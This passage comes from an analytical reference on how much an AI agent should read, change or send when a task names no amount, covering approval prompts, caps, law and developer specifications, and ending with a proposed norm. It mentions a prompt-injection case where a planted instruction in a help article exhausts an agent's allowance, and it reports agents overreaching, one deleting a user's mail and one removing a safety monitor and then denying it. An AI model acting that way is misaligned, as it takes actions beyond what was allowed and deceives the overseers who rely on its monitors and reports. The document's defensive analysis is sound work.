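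People had nothing real at stake in the simulation and might be more careful with their own money. Still, even the most protective design let through about 40% of the overreach. A company that relies on a person to catch overreach can expect that person to miss much of it.

### A prompt about the total

Yan's prompts described one action at a time, including any money, recipient or data involved. Such prompts are of little use when the problem is quantity, because the six-hundredth record looks much like the first. Approving records one by one also takes too long. Participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, so approving 1,000 records would take more than two hours.

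A prompt triggered by a running total could show an employee how many records the agent has changed, how many more it plans to change, and how many similar tasks needed. For example, it could say, "This agent has opened 40 customer records for one ticket; most tickets need three." Forty separate prompts would not show the employee that this total is unusual. The single prompt could also appear just once, and only on unusual tasks.

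Du and colleagues propose showing users the rule and the measured quantity when an agent exceeds a limit, but they tested RATION without human users. None of Yan's prompts depended on a total. No one seems to have published a test of whether such prompts lead to better decisions. Like ordinary prompts, they could fail because an employee who trusts the agent may accept 40 records as readily as three. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same excessive task and showing only one group the total.

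The employee's answer should also have a definite meaning. If the employee approves 400 more records, the software should raise the limit by 400 instead of removing it. The agent's question should be equally specific. When Pochampally answered agents' questions with a plain yes, the agents took the action after 97.5% of simple requests for permission and 65.0% of questions that offered an alternative.

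### Using up an allowance on purpose

An attacker who can't steal much under a limit may still use the limit to stop the agent from working, much as a malicious website can exhaust a shared privacy budget. Suppose a support agent reads the same help article on every ticket, and someone hides an instruction in it to open five unrelated records first. The agent then reaches its limit before it opens the customer's record, and the whole support desk stops.

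This is usually better than losing the whole database, although customers have to wait for their answers. The company can reduce the disruption by reserving one of the five records for the customer who opened the ticket. It can also alert an employee when an unusual number of tickets reach the limit on the same day, because those tickets probably share a cause.

If the software asks an employee for approval each time the agent reaches the limit, the attacker can also use up the employee's time. Answering 300 requests a day at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours. The employee might start approving them without reading, or raise the limit to make them stop, which would give the attacker more records. After several similar requests in a row, the software should keep the limit in place and ask someone to investigate the cause.

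### Whether agents should see what remains

An agent that knows its remaining allowance can plan around it. With 600 changes left and 1,000 records to move, it can ask for a larger allowance before it starts. It can also open the most relevant records first and stop while it still has enough left to undo its work. Ye and Tan sent their agents regular messages about their budgets but didn't test the effect of those messages separately.

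An attacker who knows the limit can stay just below it, as Cloudflare believes its intruder did after looking up Salesforce's limits. An agent that knows it may open five records might also open all five even if it needs fewer.

The company can show the agent its hard limit and keep a lower, hidden threshold that alerts an employee. If the agent may open five records per ticket but rarely needs more than three, the employee could get an alert when the agent opens all five on ten tickets in an hour. Hiding the hard limit as well wouldn't help much, because the agent can count its own calls.

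## What a norm of reasonable scope would say

Most requests to an agent contain no number. A user who writes "clean up my inbox" hasn't said whether that means 40 messages or 4,000, and when a request is new, the company has no past tasks from which to learn a threshold. The agent then has to infer the request's reasonable scope, meaning the amount, pace and breadth of action that the task warrants. People who act for others have always had to do this, and several areas of law describe how.

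### What the law lets a human agent infer

In the United States, the usual reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Zhang and colleagues take their account of delegation from it, in which an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The Restatement's comments treat a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent, so the Restatement's rules apply to AI agents only by analogy.

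Under Section 2.02, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, along with any acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent's authority depends on how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the instructions in context.

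At the support desk, a ticket from customer 4,711 implies authority to open that customer's record. It also implies authority to open the account that paid the invoice, because doing so is incidental to answering the ticket. Opening 100,000 records is neither necessary nor incidental to answering it, even though the software permits each read.

Under the definition, authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands at the moment of acting, so a surprising quantity can reduce it. Suppose an office assistant is told to throw out the old boxes in the basement, expects a dozen and finds 3,000. The assistant now has a reason to doubt that the manager meant all of them.

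The test provides no figure, and courts mostly apply it after the event, for example when a principal denies having authorised a contract.

### Laws that limit amounts

US health privacy law deals with quantity more directly. The "minimum necessary" rule in the regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires a hospital or insurer to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only as much patient information as it needs for the purpose. It can't use a patient's entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. It can write a standard protocol that sets the amount for routine disclosures, but it has to review each unusual request individually.

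This division would suit a support desk, where thresholds learned from past tickets can serve as the standard protocol and an employee can review the rare account merger that needs 200 records. But the rule doesn't apply when a doctor requests information to treat a patient, because regulators worried that a limit could delay or impair care.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies a similar principle, data minimisation, to personal data. Article 5 requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Article 25 requires an organisation's default settings to meet this standard, including for the amount of data collected and the extent of the processing. A company could have trouble defending a default that lets its agent read the whole customer table when nearly every ticket needs three records or fewer.

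Both laws set the limit by purpose and leave the organisation to work out the number. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 sets numbers instead. It bans or restricts deals that would give parties linked to China, Russia and four other countries access to sensitive data about Americans. For most data, it applies only above a stated quantity.

| Kind of data | Rule applies above |
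|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

A company has to add up its deals with the same foreign party over the preceding 12 months, so it can't avoid the rule by splitting a sale into parts. In effect, the rule limits breadth over a sliding window of a year, with a separate total for each pair of parties and a different $L$ for each kind of data.

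Database researchers had doubted that anyone could justify one cutoff over another. The department's figures are all powers of ten, which suggests that it wanted only the right order of magnitude. But the figures address a national security risk, so they don't show how much an agent should read, and an agent that opened 9,999 health records without a reason would still have done something badly wrong.

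### When effort was the limit

US computer crime law has no comparable test of quantity. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that his job allowed him to use. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The provision covers people who enter parts of a computer system that are off limits to them, not people who misuse the parts they may enter. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry.

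If the gate to the customer table is up, it is up for every record, however many have already been opened, as with a stateless check. The Court had good reason to read a criminal law narrowly, since the government's reading could have made it a crime to read the news on a work computer. But the decision is about what that law punishes, and an employer can still tell its staff, or its agents, to open only the records they need.

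The Court had given more weight to effort in a 1989 privacy case, Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Journalists wanted the FBI's compilation of one man's arrests and convictions. Much of this information was already public but scattered across courthouses and police stations. The Court let the FBI withhold the compilation. It reasoned that the scattered records had a "practical obscurity" because finding them took a diligent search, and that a single computerised summary was very different from them.

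An agent can remove practical obscurity without anyone building a central database. If it takes a person 20 hours to assemble a stranger's history from 40 public websites, few people would do it out of curiosity. But a user could have an agent do it over lunch, using only public pages.

Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani turned this idea into a rough measurement in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014). They compared the costs of different ways for police to follow a suspect. Covert pursuit by car cost about $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker used for 28 days cost about $0.36 an hour, more than 700 times less. Under their rule of thumb, a new technique violates people's expectations of privacy if it is about ten times cheaper than the one before.

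This test would flag too much if it were applied to agents. A support worker who earns $24 an hour and opens a record every 30 seconds costs 20 cents per record. Copying the whole table would cost $20,000 at that rate, and an agent might do it for less than a dollar. But agents have also made it far cheaper to summarise a long report, which harms nobody. A steep fall in cost is better treated as a sign that an old limit has disappeared and someone should decide whether to replace it.

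STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions each for its 2027 edition. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but their submissions are public and carry their names, and each one needs a video of an author explaining the work.

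The quota doesn't cap total submissions. In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665, whereas the two previous editions had drawn about 800. The quota does stop one person from submitting 50 papers, and it is hard to evade because a researcher can't easily acquire a second public name. It doesn't account for merit, so it excludes an author's sixth paper even if that paper is better than others it admits. The advantage is that the committee can count papers before any reviewer spends time on them.

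### What developers already ask of models

AI companies have begun to write down how a model should handle details that a request leaves out. OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, explains that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

OpenAI (2025, October version) required the model and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy". This covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause (such as spending money or accessing data) and the points at which it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a structured form, with fields such as allowed tools, deadline and maximum cost. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything the model proposes a $4,000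 budget and a 24-hour deadline. Every scope also needs a timer, and when it runs out the model stops until somebody confirms a new scope.

Money and time therefore have their own fields, but there is none for the number of messages, records or people, although a developer could put that number under the constraints on each tool. Sub-agents must work under the same scope, but the text doesn't specify whether ten sub-agents would share the $4,000 or get $4,000 each.

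The October 2025 version told the model to assume that a user making an ambiguous request wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. It also told the model to keep each action proportionate to the objective and to disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. In one example, a user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional mail. The recommended reply offers to list the newsletters first and to archive the old mail instead of deleting it. The example shows how to be careful with actions that are hard to undo, but it doesn't show how to judge an amount, because the reply would be equally sensible for 30 messages or 3,000.

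OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. Under the new text, a model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, so permission to delete 500 messages today doesn't carry over to next week.

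Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Under a new note, the model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. The section on side effects has moved from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the user level, so a user can explicitly tell the model to give side effects less weight. That is reasonable when the side effects are on the user's own files but less so when they are on strangers' inboxes, although minimising harm remains one of the new version's five core values.

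Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The changed bank details seem to be one such example, since almost anyone would check before paying. A harder case is a bill from the usual supplier, payable to the usual account, for four times the usual amount.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on rules. It compares the model to a conscientious professional, who stays within the scope of what others have asked and authorised. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, it recommends that the model keep working and make its choices clear and reversible. A pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. The model may also bring the work to an orderly close if more and more activity builds up around a question that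 is already settled. This last passage concerns the amount of activity, but it gives no way to judge when that amount is excessive.

Both documents describe what the companies intend, and models don't always behave that way. Pochampally used pairs of situations that differed in one feature to see what makes a model act without asking. All ten models were 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to take an action when the user hadn't requested it. Making the action irreversible reduced the rate by 17 to 63 points, though some of those pairs also differed in other ways. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. Pochampally didn't vary the amount, so the test can't show whether models notice the difference between 5 messages and 500.

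### Four candidate norms

A norm for amounts has to work on very different tasks. Four examples cover much of the range:

- The support agent answers a ticket that needs two records. Now and then, a ticket requires a merger of 200 accounts.
- A user asks an agent to clean up an inbox that contains 4,000 old promotional messages.
- A researcher asks for a search of the literature on a topic, and the relevant material runs to 5,000 web pages.
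- The owner of a small business asks an agent to find possible customers and write to them. The agent finds 500 strangers.

The simplest norm is a fixed cap, such as 100 records, changes, pages or messages per task, unless someone agrees to more. A second is human pace, which limits the agent to what a competent person could do in the same time. A third is proportion to the task, which means the agent does as much as the task needs and no more. Under a fourth, the agent asks first if the amount would be at least ten times what its principal would expect.

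The table is based on assumed human times of 30 seconds to open a record, two minutes to read a web page and five minutes to write to a stranger.

| Norm | Support ticket | Inbox | Literature search | Outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 100 | Allows 98 needless records, but stops a merger | Stops after 2.5% of the messages | Stops after 2% of the pages | Allows 100 messages |
| Human pace | Allows 20 records in ten minutes | No clear answer | Takes about 21 working days | Allows all 500 in just over a working week |
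| Proportion to the task | 2 records, or 200 for a merger | All 4,000 | As many as the question needs | No natural stopping point |
| Ask at ten times the expected amount | Asks at 20 records | Asks once | Asks once, perhaps needlessly | Asks once, but only the principal |

Separate caps for each kind of action work better than a single cap, which can't fit all four tasks. The Justice Department's rule takes this approach, and its highest threshold is a thousand times its lowest. A company might allow 5 records per ticket and 10 messages to strangers, with no cap on public web pages. Such caps still block unusual work like the merger, but a persuasive email can't change them, and anyone can check whether the agent kept to them.

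Limiting agents to human pace would restore the protection that people once got from practical obscurity. But human pace is hard to define, because people use tools too. A person might need a day to sort 4,000 promotional messages by hand, but only two clicks to select and delete them all. The limit would also make the researcher wait a month for harmless reading, while the business owner's campaign would still reach everyone by the following Monday. A pace limit makes sense mainly where slowness used to protect people.

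Requiring an agent's actions to be proportionate to its task works best for the support desk and the inbox, and this standard is also closest to the law. It fails for outreach because more customers are always better for the business, so the task sets no upper limit. The standard is also only as reliable as the description of the task, which an attacker may have written.

For the last norm, let $a$ be the amount the agent plans and $e$ the amount its principal would expect. The agent asks first if

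$$a \ge 10\,e.$$

A factor of ten lets the agent be quite wrong about $e$ and still ask in the cases that matter most. If the user expects it to remove a few hundred messages, removing 800 will probably be fine, but it should ask before removing 4,000. The agent needs this leeway because it has to guess $e$, and even people differ about what others would want. Pochampally had three annotators judge 156 situations in which an agent might act or ask, and all three agreed on only 79.

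A factor of ten is far too high for actions that nobody can undo. A user who expects to spend $500 would be furious if the agent spent $4,900, which this norm allows. A factor of two would be more suitable for these actions.

Expectations could also ratchet up, as learned thresholds can. If a user approved 30 records instead of the expected 3, and 30 became the new expectation, the agent could open 299 before it had to ask again. An approval should therefore leave $e$ unchanged for the next task.

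An agent doesn't always need to ask before doing a surprising amount of work. In the literature search, the researcher may have expected the agent to read 50 pages, but probably won't object to 5,000 if they are public and the bill is small. The agent could just mention the number in its results. But if each page cost one cent to process, the search would cost $50, and the agent should ask first if the researcher expected to pay less than $5.

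### People who didn't ask for anything

None of these norms works well for the messages to 500 strangers, because none includes the burden on the recipients. If each recipient spends 30 seconds reading and deleting the message, the campaign takes up more than four hours of other people's time.

The owner's own effort used to keep this in check. Let $V$ be the value of a new customer, $c$ the cost of writing one message and $p$ the share of recipients who become customers. Writing is worthwhile for the owner when

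$$p > \frac{c}{V}.$$

Suppose a customer is worth $100. An owner whose time is worth $30 an hour spends $2.50 worth of time on each five-minute message, so writing by hand makes sense only if at least one recipient in 40 becomes a customer. If an agent writes each message for one cent, one in 10,000 is enough. If each of the other 9,999 people spent 30 seconds on the message, they would together lose about 83 hours so that the owner could gain one $100 customer.

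The owner's approval doesn't solve this, since the campaign benefits the owner but bothers the strangers. Actual authority doesn't solve it either, because a principal can authorise an agent to annoy people. The norm therefore needs a separate condition that the principal can't waive. For example, the agent could write only to people who have a specific reason to be interested, which might reduce the 500 to 60. It could also write to 20 of them first and continue only if some reply.

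The burden that the literature search puts on others depends on how fast the agent requests pages from each site. If the 5,000 pages are spread across 300 websites, each site gets about 17 requests and nobody will notice. If they are all on one small journal's server, requesting ten pages a second might make the site unusable for other readers. At one page a second, the search would take 83 minutes and probably disturb no one.

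At the support desk, the people affected are the customers whose records the agent reads. They can't object at the time, and an employee who approves 40 records may not think of them. Keeping the number of records in proportion to the task protects customers better than asking the employee does.

Even a considerate agent can't see what other agents are doing. If 1,000 businesses each send the same person one reasonable message, only that person or their mail provider can count all 1,000. STOC's reviewers were in a similar position to the recipient, because each additional paper may have seemed reasonable to its author.

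### What restraint costs in speed

People use agents because agents are fast. At ten pages a second, an agent can finish the literature search in about eight minutes instead of 21 working days, and a norm that held it to human pace would remove nearly all of that advantage. The HIPAA exemption for treatment shows that lawmakers, too, sometimes consider speed more important than a limit.

Most of an agent's speed, however, comes from reading, comparing and drafting, which the better norms don't restrict. An agent could sort all 4,000 messages or draft all its letters in minutes, then ask one question before deleting or sending anything. If the user answers within a minute, the norm has barely slowed the work.

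Asking a question causes a longer delay if the user is away. An agent that asks at 11 pm may wait until 8 am to finish an eight-minute job. It can often avoid this by settling the amount at the start, as in OpenAI's example of the London trip. Otherwise it can do the reversible parts first, so that only deleting or sending has to wait.

The objection is much stronger in emergencies. If an intruder has taken over 10,000 customer accounts, an agent that locks all of them within a minute does far more good than one that stops to ask after the first 100. A company that wants this has to authorise the large number in advance, for that one kind of action. Locking accounts is a good candidate because staff can unlock them later.

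Frequent questions could also cause approval fatigue, as OpenAI warned in the October 2025 version, so the norm should lead to a question only occasionally. No one seems to have measured how often a tenfold threshold would lead to a question in ordinary work, or how much time those questions would take.

### A norm in the model and a limit outside it

A company can train or instruct the model to follow a norm, and it can have separate software enforce a limit. Unlike software that only counts, a model that follows a norm can tell an account merger from a speculative search for information, judge whether a stranger has any reason to want a message, and make a sensible guess about a task it has not been given before.

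But the norm works only when the model follows it. OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's mail after losing the instruction to wait, and it could have lost an instruction about amounts in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that making models reason more left their rate of overreach almost unchanged, at 19.1% compared with 19.3%, so a company can't expect extra reasoning alone to produce restraint. OpenAI has also disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A model also usually sees only its own session, so it can't keep a total across hundreds of tickets.

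A limit enforced outside the model still holds when the model is confused, deceived or dishonest, provided the agent can't alter the counter. But it doesn't show whether the actions below the limit were necessary.

Suppose the support desk handles 300 tickets a day, each ticket needs two records and the limit is five.

| Protection | How the agent behaves | Needless records per day |
|---|---|---|
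| Limit only | Opens five records on every ticket | 900 |
| Norm only | Follows the norm on 297 tickets and fails on 3 | Up to nearly the whole table |
| Both | Follows the norm on 297 tickets and opens five records on 3 | 9 |
| Both | An attacker controls it on every ticket | 900 |

The norm mostly guides what an agent does on ordinary days, while the limit matters most on the worst days, so the two should be set on different grounds. The norm depends on what each task needs. An agent that may open five records still has no reason to open five when two are enough. The company should set the limit high enough for nearly all legitimate tasks, but no higher than the loss it can bear.

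### A wording

Proportion to the task is the best starting point because it is closest to the legal standard and gives sensible results for three of the four tasks. The agent can misjudge what a task needs, so it should also ask about surprising amounts. Outreach needs a separate condition covering people other than the principal. The wording below is original to this reference, not taken from any law or developer's document, and its factors of ten and two are untested judgements.

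> When nobody has stated an amount, do only what the task needs. Before you start, estimate how much you will read, change, send and spend, including the work of any agents you start. Ask first if the amount would be at least ten times what your principal expects, or at least twice what they expect if the work can't be undone or burdens other people. If you are only reading, and it is harmless and costs little, you can report the amount afterwards instead. Even if your principal would allow more, write to strangers only if they have a reason to want the message, and use other people's services at a pace that doesn't disrupt them. An approval covers only the amount it names. When you reach a limit, don't look for a way around it. Stop and report what you have done.
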